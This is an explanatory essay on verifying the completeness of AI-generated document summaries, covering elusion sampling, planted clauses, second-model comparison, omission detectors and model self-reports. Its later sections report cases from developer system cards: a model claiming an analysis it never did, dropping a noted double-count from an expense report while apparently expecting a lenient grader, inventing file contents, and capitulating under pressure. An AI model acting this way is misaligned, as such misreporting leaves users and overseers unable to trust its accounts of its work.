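Recognising the problem still took many people and several weeks. Anthropic began investigating in early March but found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. A single user could have suspected a decline but could not have told it from bad luck. Anthropic found the effect of the word limit by removing lines from the instructions one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations.

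Programming makes this learning easier because many mistakes cause visible failures. *Kind and Wicked* (Walton, 2024), a developer's essay, calls computer science a "kind" environment partly because compilers and interpreters flag errors immediately. Programmers also run the code, often within minutes of receiving it, and can see when an agent repeats a step or forgets a decision.

The same faults could go unnoticed in a summary. If an agent reading contracts forgot why it had marked one for a second look, it might leave that contract off the list. A 100-word limit would produce a shorter summary, which a busy reader might even prefer.

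Running a program does not reveal every error. The insecure code in Ibrahim and colleagues' example may run perfectly until somebody attacks it, so a programmer could use many such programs without learning that they were unsafe. Some document work, however, does provide feedback on completeness. If a model lists unpaid invoices, an accountant can compare their total with the ledger balance, and a missing invoice will usually leave a difference. After a year of monthly lists, the accountant would have good evidence of how often the model misses one. The contract team has no such total, so a year of similar jobs would teach it mainly how often the listed contracts are wrong.

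## How to check completeness without reading everything

An accountant can check a list of unpaid invoices against the ledger, but the contract team has no total that would show its list is incomplete, so it has to gather its own evidence of what the model missed. The fifth premise is that gathering this evidence takes as much work as reading the whole folder.

The most natural check is to open the passages the model cites, which is quick because the citations show the reader where to look. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation improves people's decisions only if it makes the answer easier to verify. In one of its examples, an AI says only that a maze has a route to the exit, so a person has to search the maze to confirm it. If the AI also highlights the route, the person can trace it in moments.

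Fok and Weld compiled 29 experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's advice and explanations. People and AI together clearly did better than either alone in only five, and in all five the explanation let people check the answer. This pattern is less striking than it looks, because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking.

The maze also shows the limit of this kind of check, because another route may exist even if the highlighted one runs through a wall. A quoted clause is like the highlighted route in that the team can check it and confirm that the contract belongs on the list. The 966 contracts that aren't on the list have no quoted clause to check, so this method can't show whether any were missed.

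Opening cited passages therefore measures only precision, like the earlier check of the 34 listed contracts. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no such check can put a useful limit on the number of misses. The listed contracts would look the same even if all 966 unlisted ones contained the clause. To get a useful limit, the team would have to read some unlisted contracts or make an assumption about them.

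### Sampling the unlisted contracts

The team can number the 966 unlisted contracts, have a computer pick some of the numbers at random, and read those contracts in full. Lawyers who review documents for litigation call this an elusion test, because it estimates the elusion rate, which is 8 in 966 here.

If the team reads a sample of 100 contracts, there is a 42% chance that the sample includes none of the eight missed contracts and the team wrongly concludes that the list was complete. The chance that the sample leaves out the first missed contract is 866/966. If it does, the chance that it also leaves out the second is 865/965, and the fractions continue in this way to 859/959 for the eighth. Multiplying all eight gives 42%. With a sample of 300, the fractions run from 666/966 to 659/959 and their product is 5%.

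The team doesn't know that there are eight misses, so it has to use a clean sample to put a limit on how many there could be. If a share *p* of the unlisted contracts contains the clause, the chance of finding none in *n* contracts is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If a sample of *n* items contains no misses, the rate of misses is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Medical researchers apply the same rule to side effects that nobody in a trial experienced, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

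By this rule, if 100 contracts all turn out clean, the miss rate could still be as high as 3%, or 29 contracts. The table gives exact limits, which are slightly tighter because the team draws from a finite folder without repeats. The reading times again assume 250 words a minute.

| Unlisted contracts read | Reading time | Chance of finding none of the eight | Most misses possible after a clean sample (95% confidence) | Lowest recall this allows |
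|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 hours | 42% | 27 | 54% |
| 300 | 15 hours | 5% | 8 | 80% |
| 500 | 25 hours | 0.3% | 4 | 89% |
| 750 | 37.5 hours | under 0.001% | 1 | 97% |

A sample of 300 will usually contain a miss or two. Two is the most likely number, and would suggest about six misses in the whole pile and a recall of 83%, close to the true 80%. The estimate is rough, since two misses in 300 are also consistent with 17 in the pile and a recall of 65%. But after 15 hours of reading instead of nearly 50, the team member who had assumed the list was 94% complete would learn that it was at best 94% complete and probably much less. Whether that is worth 15 hours depends on how much harm a missed clause could do.

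The bottom row shows how quickly the required reading grows. To be confident of a recall above 95%, the team would have to read more than three quarters of the pile and find no misses. A cleverer audit would not reduce the reading much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, to rule out *m* or more misses when there are none, any valid method must read a number of unlisted items on the order of the pile's size divided by *m*. This holds even if the method chooses each contract based on the previous ones and also reads everything on the list. Halving the number of misses the team is willing to risk therefore roughly doubles its reading.

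Sampling takes much less reading when the items are common. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on improving model-written code, used Claude Opus 5.5 to screen titles and abstracts. An engineer who couldn't see the model's decisions then screened a random sample of 322 records and included 53. The model had excluded two of those 53, so its estimated recall was about 96%, with a 95% interval of roughly 87% to 99%. A sample of 322 from the contract folder would contain only about 13 change-of-control clauses, compared with the 53 relevant records in the review's sample.

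Elusion rates are also easy to misread when relevant items are rare. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in legal review on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. In the contract folder, two points would be 19 contracts, more than twice the number the model missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the example of a collection in which 1% of the items are relevant and an audit shows that missed items make up no more than 0.5% of the collection. The guaranteed recall is then only 50%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says vendors and commentators have "grossly exaggerated" how accurately sampling can estimate recall, partly by quoting margins of error that don't apply to recall.

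The exact limits also assume that the person reading the sample never overlooks a clause, but experts looking for omissions often overlook them. If she notices only four clauses in five, the upper limit on misses after a clean sample is about a quarter higher than the table shows. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a post from an association of legal document specialists, warns of bias when reviewers know that every document in front of them has already been judged irrelevant. The team could reduce this bias by mixing some of the listed contracts, unmarked, into the sample, which would also show how many known clauses the reader overlooks.

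If the sample reveals misses, the team will probably improve its request and run the model again. The team then needs a fresh sample to test the new list. The old sample helped shape the new request, so the new list would probably look better on those contracts than on the rest.

### Planting known clauses

Sampling takes a lot of reading because most of the contracts the team reads contain nothing of interest. A quicker test is to plant clauses in known places and count how many the model finds. The team copies the folder and picks 20 contracts it has read and knows contain no change-of-control clause, such as some from its elusion sample. It inserts a clause into the copy of each of these contracts and runs the same request on the copied folder.

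If the model finds 18 of the 20 planted clauses, its measured recall is 90%. With so few clauses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%, which includes the true recall of 80%. Planting more clauses requires almost no extra reading, so the team might plant 100. If the model found 90 of them, the interval would narrow to between 83% and 94%, which excludes the true recall.

That could easily happen if the plants were easier to find than the real clauses. Suppose the eight missed contracts all treat a sale of shares as an "assignment", while every planted clause has the heading "Change of Control". The model could find all the plants and still miss all eight. Adding more plants reduces the uncertainty due to chance but not this bias.

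*Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes a system that checks clinical trial reports for discrepancies. The researchers tested it on errors they had inserted. Average recall was 99.3% when a language model helped match labels, but the researchers call this "within-library recall" because it covers only the kinds of error they inserted.

Invented errors can be easier to detect. Fox and colleagues found that the same model ranked a flawed medical text below its correct version 94% of the time when the researchers had made the errors, and 83% of the time with errors curated by physicians. A team can narrow this gap by planting real clauses from other companies' contracts, in varied wording and in the places where such clauses normally appear.

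Planted clauses are most reliable for checking whether the model received the text at all. The team could put one in the last contract of a merged file, one in a scan and one in an appendix. If the model misses the clause in the scan but finds it in the same contract saved as text, file conversion is probably the cause. This test works even if the planted clauses aren't worded like the real ones, and it takes a few minutes.

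### Comparing two models' lists

The team could also give the folder to a second model and compare the two lists. Suppose that after the team reads both lists and removes the wrong entries, the second model's list has 30 real clauses, and 27 of them are among the 32 on the first model's list.

Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations they can't count directly, a method called capture–recapture. They catch, mark and release some fish, then later make a second catch. If 90% of the second catch is marked, they infer that the first catch took about 90% of the fish in the lake. Here the first model found 27 of the second model's 30 clauses, or 90%. If the 32 clauses it found in all are also 90% of the total, the document has 32 ÷ 0.9, or about 36.

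The true total is 40. The method assumes that one model finding a clause doesn't change the chance that the other will find it. If that were true, models with 80% and 75% recall would be expected to share 40 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 24 clauses, and the formula would give exactly 40. These two shared 27 because both found the plainly worded clauses and tended to miss the odd ones. Together they found 35, so the formula gives an estimate of one missing clause, although five are actually missing.

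This error usually makes the lists look more complete than they are, because a clause that is hard for one model to find is often hard for another. Running the same model twice is probably worse, because both runs share all of its weaknesses. A second list from a different kind of search, such as a paralegal's keyword search for "assignment" and "merger", would probably give a better estimate even if it found fewer clauses.

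*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a more elaborate method of the same family to legal and scientific document review. The method estimates how many relevant documents reviewers have not yet found, so they can stop once they reach a target recall. The researchers report good results in simulations, but they first had to design a new way of choosing documents, because the estimator needs the same documents to be found more than once, independently, and ordinary review does not do this.

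Two lists are useful even without the formula. The second model found three clauses that the first missed, so the first list's recall is at most 32 out of 35, or 91%. Those clauses also account for three of the eight missing contracts, and the team can now act on those three.

### Asking about one thing at a time

A second model can also review the first one's work. However, models have been surprisingly bad at spotting important omissions when they are simply given the documents and the summary and asked whether anything is missing.

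Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested a very easy version of checking for omissions. They gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked for exactly what was missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, and inputs averaged only 5,000 tokens. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on the code.

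Researchers also tested three of the models on finding added lines instead of removed ones. The models scored about 99.5% on poetry and at least 86% on code, but their scores were 56.9% lower on average when they had to find removed lines. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which makes them less reliable for checking a nearly complete document. Fu and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism, by which a model relates parts of its input to one another, has trouble with gaps because a gap contains no text to attend to. Marking each gap visibly raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation.

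The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The comparison function in a word processor will list every deletion between two drafts of a contract, so that task doesn't require a model. But a list of everything a summary leaves out would be useless, so the checker has to judge which omissions matter.

Fox and colleagues studied this harder problem by giving models the transcript of a medical consultation and asking them to judge a note based on it. They tried eight versions of the request, varying whether it mentioned completeness, whether the model answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. One thing they measured was how often a model rated a flawed note below an otherwise identical note without the flaw, where guessing would give 50%. Across the eight versions, this rate was 79% to 94% when the flaw was an added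 or altered statement, but 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

In practice, a checker sees only one note and has to decide whether to flag it as incomplete. Rewording the request, taking more votes and having software rewrite the prompt mostly changed how readily the models flagged notes, without making them usefully better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. Fox and colleagues argue that asking whether anything is missing gives a model nothing to check, while a statement added to the note can be compared with the transcript.

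To find what a note omits, a system can list the facts in the transcript and check whether the note contains each one. One version does this in separate steps. A model first lists the facts without seeing the note, about 39 on average. A further step removes poor entries and grades the importance of the rest, and then a model checks the note for each remaining fact. The system raises an alarm if any critical fact is absent. Another version asks a single model to list and check the facts in one long answer.

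| Method of checking | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes wrongly flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question, eight yes-or-no votes | 42.3% | 32.1% | $0.035 |
| Best hand-written prompt about omissions | 8.4% | 2.7% | $0.005 |
| Facts listed and checked in one answer | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |
| Facts listed, graded and checked in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |

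The improvement is modest, and even the better method missed nearly two thirds of the notes with an omission. When the deleted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, the stepwise method flagged none of the 57 notes and the single answer flagged four. About a third of the improvement came from giving the model the list of facts, and most of the rest came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact.

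The open question can work somewhat better than the table suggests. Fox and colleagues' main model answered it without extended reasoning. With a large reasoning budget, its score for ranking incomplete notes below complete ones rose from 57% to 67%, but a simpler stepwise version scored 79% on the same notes. A Gemini model given one of the open prompts flagged about a fifth of the incomplete notes and fewer than 4% of the complete ones.

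The settings also worked poorly on real notes written by commercial products, where the single-answer method flagged 85% of notes with a confirmed omission but also 44% of notes in which a panel had confirmed no fault. After the researchers reset its threshold, it flagged 32% and 5%, respectively. The stepwise version also raised too many false alarms, but when it flagged a note with a confirmed omission, about three quarters of the time it named the missing fact the panel had identified. A user can look up a named fact in seconds, which is the kind of easy verification Fok and Weld have in mind.

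For the contracts, the equivalent is to ask the model 966 separate questions, one for each unlisted contract. The model should quote the clause if there is one and otherwise quote the closest passage. A lawyer could then skim 966 short extracts and notice that one treats a sale of shares as an assignment. Fok and Weld make a similar suggestion for an AI that has to say which of a maze's three exits is nearest. They expect that drawing only the route to the chosen exit would not help people much, but that drawing the shortest route to each exit would.

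Suppose these questions recover six of the eight missing contracts and wrongly flag another ten. The team reads 16 contracts and raises its recall from 80% to 95%. But it doesn't know its recall, because asking about each contract separately finds more of the missing contracts without measuring how many remain. A model that misunderstands the clause will repeat that mistake across all 966 contracts. To find out how complete the new list is, the team still has to sample the 950 contracts the model didn't flag.

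Other detectors have the same limitation. OmitEHR, by Lin and colleagues, uses what it has learned from past hospital summaries to pick the 100 sentences of a new record that are most likely to belong in the summary, then has a model check whether the summary covers each one. Checking a summary takes less than 20 seconds and costs $0.03 to $0.13. OmitEHR's top ten warnings included an average of 5.6 omissions that clinicians confirmed, compared with 3.3 for a system in which a language model judged the importance of every sentence.

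Those figures measure the precision of OmitEHR's warnings. Lin and colleagues did not measure how many omissions it missed, because clinicians would have had to read entire records of about 580 sentences each. On a larger set of records, the top 100 sentences included only about half of those labelled as belonging in the summary, so OmitEHR would never have checked the rest.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether a summary includes a particular fact without asking a model for its opinion. It changes the fact in the source, for instance from "nearly three quarters" of schools to "nearly two thirds", and measures how much less probability a model assigns to the same summary. The probability should drop if the summary states the fact and change little if the fact is missing.

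The researchers tested the method on 80 pairs of summaries that were identical except that one left out a chosen fact. Using several replacements for each fact, the method gave the incomplete summary a higher omission score between 76% and 83% of the time, depending on the model. The best method that only compared texts was right 64% of the time. But the likelihood also shifted when the researchers just reworded the fact. After they adjusted a simpler version of the score for this, its results fell to between 59% and 62%. The method also needs access to a model's word-by-word probabilities, and someone has to choose the fact to test.

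### Requests with nothing to count

The fifth premise doesn't hold for the contract team's request. A change-of-control clause is defined clearly enough that a reader can open any contract and decide whether it has one. The team can therefore estimate the list's recall by checking a few hundred contracts, and planted clauses or a second list can expose some kinds of failure with much less reading. The premise does hold for finding every miss, which matters if a single overlooked contract could ruin the sale, because a sample of 300 has only a 31% chance of including that contract.

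It is also close to right about open requests such as "tell me anything important in these contracts". The team could still read a random contract, but different readers would disagree about what belonged in the summary. Fox and colleagues refer to a companion study of notes from three commercial products, in which the share of notes with something worth reporting ranged from 27.8% to 96.5% depending on how strict the standard was. An estimate of recall that varies this much with the reader's standard is a poor measure of the summary.

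People can disagree about what is relevant even in legal review, which works from written definitions of relevance. One case study credited a generative AI tool with 87.7% recall and an older machine-learning process with 64.4%. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) re-examined the comparison and found almost no difference in effectiveness when both processes followed the same rule about whether human reviewers had the final say. The reviewers, the author of the AI's prompt and the expert who graded the results had each understood relevance differently.

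A user can make an open request easier to check by listing what counts as important before reading the summary. "Anything important for the sale" might become a list of 15 kinds of clause, and the team can sample, plant or ask about each kind contract by contract. The estimates then apply only to those 15 kinds. A right of first refusal over a factory would still go unnoticed if nobody had listed it.

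Conflicts between documents are even harder to find. A thousand contracts form 499,500 pairs, and if only one pair promises two suppliers the same exclusive right, checking random pairs will almost certainly miss it. A team could ask the AI for a list of every exclusivity clause, which would be short enough to compare by eye, but it would only know to do this if it already suspected such a conflict.

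## What the model can say about its own reading

A user can ask the model whether a list is complete. The answer may help, contrary to the sixth premise that it can't because it comes from the same system that made the list. A reply such as "I reviewed all 1,000 contracts and I'm confident that these 34 are the only ones" makes several claims, about what the model opened, how sure it is and whether it left anything out. A model has much better grounds for some of these claims than for others, so a user should judge each one separately.

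### What the model received and opened

If a user asks about "the attached contract" but attaches nothing, the model has enough information to notice that the file is missing. Older models often answered anyway. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a test using CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, with all the charts removed. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

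Anthropic has run a similar test with missing text. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a set of 500 prompts that refer to missing context, such as an absent attachment or a template with unfilled placeholders. Mythos Preview handled 93.8% of these prompts correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 handled 91.8%.

Later models seem to do better, although Anthropic's newer figures come from a different kind of test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released that September, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less prone to "input hallucination" than previous models. The term means inventing or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier messages. In the test, an investigator model puts the model through about 3,200 simulated sessions, and a judge model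 scores its behaviour on this and other measures.

These results support trusting a current model to notice that a whole attachment is missing. Losses inside a file are harder to detect. If the upload software drops the second tab of a contract register, the first tab may look like a complete register, and the model can't report the loss unless the software flags it or the remaining text refers to the missing tab. Sometimes the user can catch a loss by checking how much the system received. If the contract team knows it uploaded 1,000 files, a count of 890 would expose the problem. The count should come from the software, because models are unreliable at counting items in long inputs.

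An agent has a better basis for describing what it read, because each file it opens leaves a record in its context window. It can consult that record until compaction removes it. Its account may still be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes training sessions in which the model invented file contents, citations or program output for work it had not done.

Delegation adds another risk. If a lead agent divides the 1,000 contracts among ten other agents and then tells the user that all of them have been reviewed, it is repeating what the other agents reported. Anthropic asked another of its models, Mythos 5, to review a draft of the Opus 5 report, and Mythos 5 pointed to internal evidence that Opus 5 can pass on such claims without verifying them. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to study these settings in future.

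A software log avoids both problems, since a program records each file as the agent opens it. A log can also distinguish searching files from opening them, which a user might confuse. An agent might search all 1,000 contracts for "change of control" and open only the ones that match. It could defensibly say "I went through all 1,000 contracts", but the log would list one search and a few dozen opened files.

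Suppose the log shows that the agent read 900 contracts and never searched or opened the other 100. If the clauses are spread evenly through the folder, about four of the 40 are in contracts the agent never saw, so its recall is probably no higher than 90%. The team has learned this without reading any contracts, and it knows which 100 to read next.

A log can show that the model skipped part of the material, but a complete log is much less informative, because the model can miss things in text it has opened. In the original example, all 1,000 contracts reached the model intact and it still missed eight.

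### How sure the model is

Models have some information about which of their answers are likely to be right. Steyvers and colleagues found that the internal confidence they extracted from models separated right answers from wrong ones better than readers could. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. All the models were overconfident, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. On tasks with many steps, several frontier models became more overconfident as they worked. If the same happens in document work, an agent's confidence after reading a long folder may partly reflect how much work it has done.

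A model may also state more confidence than it has. Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of Opus 5's training and found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. In one, the model had to solve a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its private reasoning, it guessed that the answer was "commonly B" and settled on B "without clearer net". It then told the user that B was the only option that kept the diagonals aligned at the shared edges, although it had done no such analysis.

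Anthropic gives no rate for this behaviour, and most of the cases involved mathematics. The review also relied heavily on other Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 summarised the episodes, various Claude models read about 400 in full, and a person examined the noteworthy claims. In Anthropic's own use of Opus 5, monitoring found that fewer than 0.01% of completions contained seriously misleading accounts of how the model had reached an answer. The monitoring may have missed some, but the figure suggests that the training cases are a poor guide to how often users will encounter the problem.

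The same report contains three tests of care and honesty on which Opus 5 did extremely well.

| Situation | What the model should do | Opus 5's result |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset has a planted flaw, or the existing code mishandles the data | Point out the problem | Did so in every case |
| A colleague supplies a faulty command for an unfamiliar tool and asks for something similar | Read the documentation before running anything | Nearly the maximum score |
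| Confusing evidence suggests that a healthy computer is faulty | Investigate and leave it running | Right conclusion every time |

The contrast may arise because each of these tests gives the model a way to find the right answer, such as inspecting the data, reading the documentation or investigating further. In the cube puzzle, the model apparently couldn't make out the pattern well enough to solve it, so it had to either admit that or guess, much as it does with a poor scan.

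The tests are also narrow. The healthy-computer test, which Anthropic calls "lazy investigation", includes only problems where the right decision is to take no action, so a hesitant model can do well without being thorough. Anthropic says this is why Opus 4.7 scored higher than Mythos 5. A model reading contracts could pass over a clause without having to decide whether to act.

People who tried Opus 5 before its release reported problems closer to the training findings. Internal users described overconfident and unsupported claims, often followed by "theatrical retractions". External users noticed the same pattern and reported that the model sometimes investigated too little or did not fully carry out its instructions. The Mythos 5 review concluded that the draft report had understated internal measurements of confident claims that the model later retracted. Anthropic revised the draft and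 plans to develop new measures of overconfidence.

Pressing the model for reassurance does little to help. Anthropic found that when users push Opus 5 to accept something it knows is incorrect, it gives in more often than Claude Sonnet 5 and Mythos Preview, though less often than Anthropic's other recent models. If a user asks "Are you sure you didn't miss the Harlow contract?" and the model apologises and adds it, the apology does not show that the contract belongs on the list, so the user still has to open the contract to check.

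Newer models do not always express more doubt when they should. On questions that models had to answer from memory, Opus 5 was right more often than Opus 4.8 but also gave more false answers. The same was true of Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5, because Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on OpenAI's report about that model, that overconfident answers had increased while partial answers presented as complete had fallen substantially. OpenAI suspected that false alarms in its measurements might explain the increase. The fall in partial answers may matter more to someone requesting a list from a long folder.

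### What developers ask for, and how users respond

In its constitution for Claude, which sets out the values it wants the model to have, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant, to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has, and to volunteer information the user would want. By that standard, a model that knows it skipped an appendix should tell the user.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking fits single answers better than lists. A list with 32 correct entries and eight missing ones is partly right, and each entry could deserve full confidence even though the list as a whole does not.

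Rules like these help only if users respond sensibly when the model expresses doubt. In a 2024 experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, most of whom saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed uncertainty in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. Their own answers were also more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested this was because they relied less on wrong answers, though they still followed some of them. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

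These people had a question and an answer in front of them, so they could reconsider the answer or look for another. A reader who sees "I'm not sure this is complete" beside a 34-item list has no particular item to reconsider. The warning may help someone who had assumed the list was complete by lowering their trust in it, but it doesn't show them where to look for missing items.

Doubt is also less useful if the model expresses it every time. In the earlier example, the team had time to reread only five of ten folders. If the model warned about the five poor lists, the team would recover 70 clauses. If it warned about four poor lists and one good one, the team would recover 58. If it gave the same warning for all ten, the team would again be choosing folders at random. Repeating the warning every time might correct a user's average level of trust, but it doesn't improve resolution, and users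 may learn to skip the warning.

### What the model left out

A model generally cannot list the details it passed over, because it has no record of them. If it doesn't recognise an assignment clause as relevant, for example, it writes nothing about the clause in its reasoning or notes. When the user later asks what is missing, the model can only reread whatever text is still in its context window with that question in mind.

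This second reading can turn up more clauses, but it has the same weaknesses as the first. If compaction has removed the original text, the model can search only its own summary, which won't contain any clause it missed. The model will therefore probably reply "I found nothing else" whether the list is complete or it has made the same mistake twice.

The model also has to judge which of the details it noticed are important. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a biology exercise in which its newest model, Mythos 5.2, was strong at reviewing literature but "poorly calibrated" about the relative importance of technical details. A model with that weakness could read every page accurately and still leave important details out of its summary. It would then use the same poor judgement to assess what it had left out.

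Sometimes, though, a model knows it has left something out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a test in which a model had to summarise a session of its own work that contained failures a user would probably miss, such as unfinished features. Opus 4.8 failed to disclose them 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic measured a further substantial improvement in Opus 5's willingness to disclose bad or lazy work. These failures were visible in the record, so the results are good evidence about candour but little evidence about clauses the model never noticed.

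Even Opus 5 did not always disclose problems it had found. While auditing expenses during a test, an early version noticed that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note, so a reader who saw only the report would have had no reason to suspect the error. Anthropic examined this case with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions, and some of these referred to a grader who might be "lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. A model generates these descriptions and they may be wrong, but the transcript shows that the note was left out.

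The sixth premise is therefore mostly right about completeness. A model's assurance that it missed nothing is weak evidence, even when the model is honest. But the premise goes too far if it means nothing a model says about its reading can help, because some statements give the user something to act on.

The most useful thing the model can report is probably the rule it used to select items. Suppose it writes, "I listed contracts that mention a change of control or a merger, and excluded general assignment clauses." A lawyer who knows that some suppliers treat a sale of shares as an assignment would see, without opening a contract, that this rule might exclude relevant ones. However, a model may describe a sensible rule that it did not follow, just as Opus 5 described an analysis it had not done. It is safer to agree on the rule before the model starts reading and then test a few excluded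 contracts against it.

A model can also name the parts it did not open, ideally using the log. "I did not read the appendices to 60 contracts" is far more useful than "this list may not be complete", because the reader then knows how much is left to check. A general caveat is much like the "all other problems" branch in the car-trouble experiment, and there is little reason to expect it to work better.

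Before it starts, the model can ask what the summary is for. It can't ask about a need it has no reason to suspect, but it may know what usually matters in the sale of a company. For a first-time seller with no checklist, a question such as "Should I include rights of first refusal over factories?" could identify an item missing from the original request.

Anthropic met several of these conditions when it had Mythos 5 review its report on Opus 5. The reviewer was a different model and had access to many of the internal discussions behind the draft. Anthropic also told it what the report was for and asked specifically whether the report left out important concerns. Mythos 5 pointed out that the draft lacked discussion of delegated work and understated the evidence of overconfidence, and it was clear enough for Anthropic to check both points. Anthropic did not report how many concerns the reviewer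 had missed.

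## When relying on a summary becomes over-reliance

A team that can't tell how complete its list is may still be right to use it. Whether it over-relies depends on how much time and money a further check would take and how much harm that check would prevent. Distrust can also do harm. Ibrahim and colleagues treat under-reliance as the opposite failure, in which people ignore sound advice or avoid a useful system.

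### What people would do without the summary

Without an AI summary, many folders would probably go unread. At $150 an hour and two minutes a page, including a little time for notes, a lawyer would charge $10,000 to read all 1,000 contracts. A small company might decline to pay that. It would then go into the sale without contacting any of the 40 suppliers whose contracts have a change-of-control clause. With the model's list, it could contact 32 of them.

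Human reviewers also miss things. In a 2010 study, Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot had two new teams review 5,000 documents that had been part of a review by 225 lawyers for Verizon's acquisition of the telephone company MCI. Each team found only about half of the documents the original lawyers had marked as relevant. Of the documents that at least one new team marked as relevant, both marked only about 28%. The original lawyers made mistakes too, so "about half" measures agreement with them more than the share of relevant documents each team found.

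Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack used a firmer standard in their 2011 study, because a senior lawyer had settled disputed judgements in the data. Across five review tasks, human reviewers averaged 59% recall and 32% precision, while reviews in which software did most of the sorting averaged 77% recall and 85% precision. The difference in precision was far too large to be chance, but the difference in recall was not statistically significant. Grossman and Cormack chose two of the strongest teams to represent software, and Cormack led one of them.

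Both studies predate language models. Relevance to a lawsuit is also a vaguer standard than the presence of a clause, so a lawyer reading for change-of-control clauses would probably do better than 59%. If she found three in four, reading the whole folder would cost $10,000 and turn up 30 of the 40 clauses, two fewer than the model found. Someone who rejects the model's list because it is only 80% complete should ask how complete the replacement would be.

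People who rely on a model can still correct it if they know the material. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Yale study in which first-year medical students revised their own clinical notes with the help of AI drafts. The drafts often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted, but the students generally maintained the quality of their notes. They could compare the drafts with what they had already written, whereas someone who asks for a summary of an unread file has no notes of their own to check it against.

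A summary can leave someone worse off than no summary if it replaces a question they would otherwise have asked. For example, a person who knows that nobody has read a relative's medical file will probably ask the doctor about allergies, but might not ask after reading a tidy summary that doesn't mention any.

### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth making when the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. If a check costs *C* and recovers *k* missed items, it is worthwhile when the average harm per missed item exceeds the break-even point, *C* / *k*.

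The 966 unlisted contracts total 1,932 pages. Reading them at two minutes a page takes 64.4 hours and costs $9,660. The break-even point depends on how many clauses the team expects to recover.

| Assumption about the unlisted contracts | Clauses recovered | Harm per missed clause at which reading breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Eight misses, and the reader finds them all | 8 | $1,208 |
| Eight misses, and the reader finds three in four | 6 | $1,610 |
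| The list is 94% complete, so about two misses | 2 | $4,830 |
| Only one miss | 1 | $9,660 |

The first two rows use the true number of misses. The third uses the number assumed by the team member who checked the 34 listed contracts and took the 94% precision she found to mean that the list was 94% complete. Her mistake makes her break-even point four times that of the first row. The last row assumes a user who thinks the model missed just one clause.

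Suppose each missed clause would cost the company $3,000. The user in the last row expects to spend $9,660 on reading to save $3,000, and sensibly decides not to read. But a reader who found six of the eight clauses would save $18,000, so the decision costs the company $8,340. The loss grows with the cost of a missed clause until that cost reaches $9,660, when even this user would read. Just below that point, the loss is about $48,000.

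Outside this range, the same mistaken belief does no damage. Whether the model missed one clause or eight, the reading isn't worth paying for at $500 per missed clause and is worth paying for at $20,000. Users therefore only need an estimate good enough to put them on the right side of the break-even point, and a rough one will do when the stakes are very low or very high.

Too little trust also costs money. The reading costs $9,660, so a user who believes that the model missed 20 clauses would pay for it if each missed clause cost more than $483. If each one costs $1,000 but the reader finds six, the reading saves only $6,000.

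In practice, the team doesn't know that there are eight misses, so it can be worth reading a random sample before deciding. Reading 300 unlisted contracts would cost $3,000 at these rates. If the team goes on to read the rest, that money isn't wasted, because it won't have to read those 300 again.

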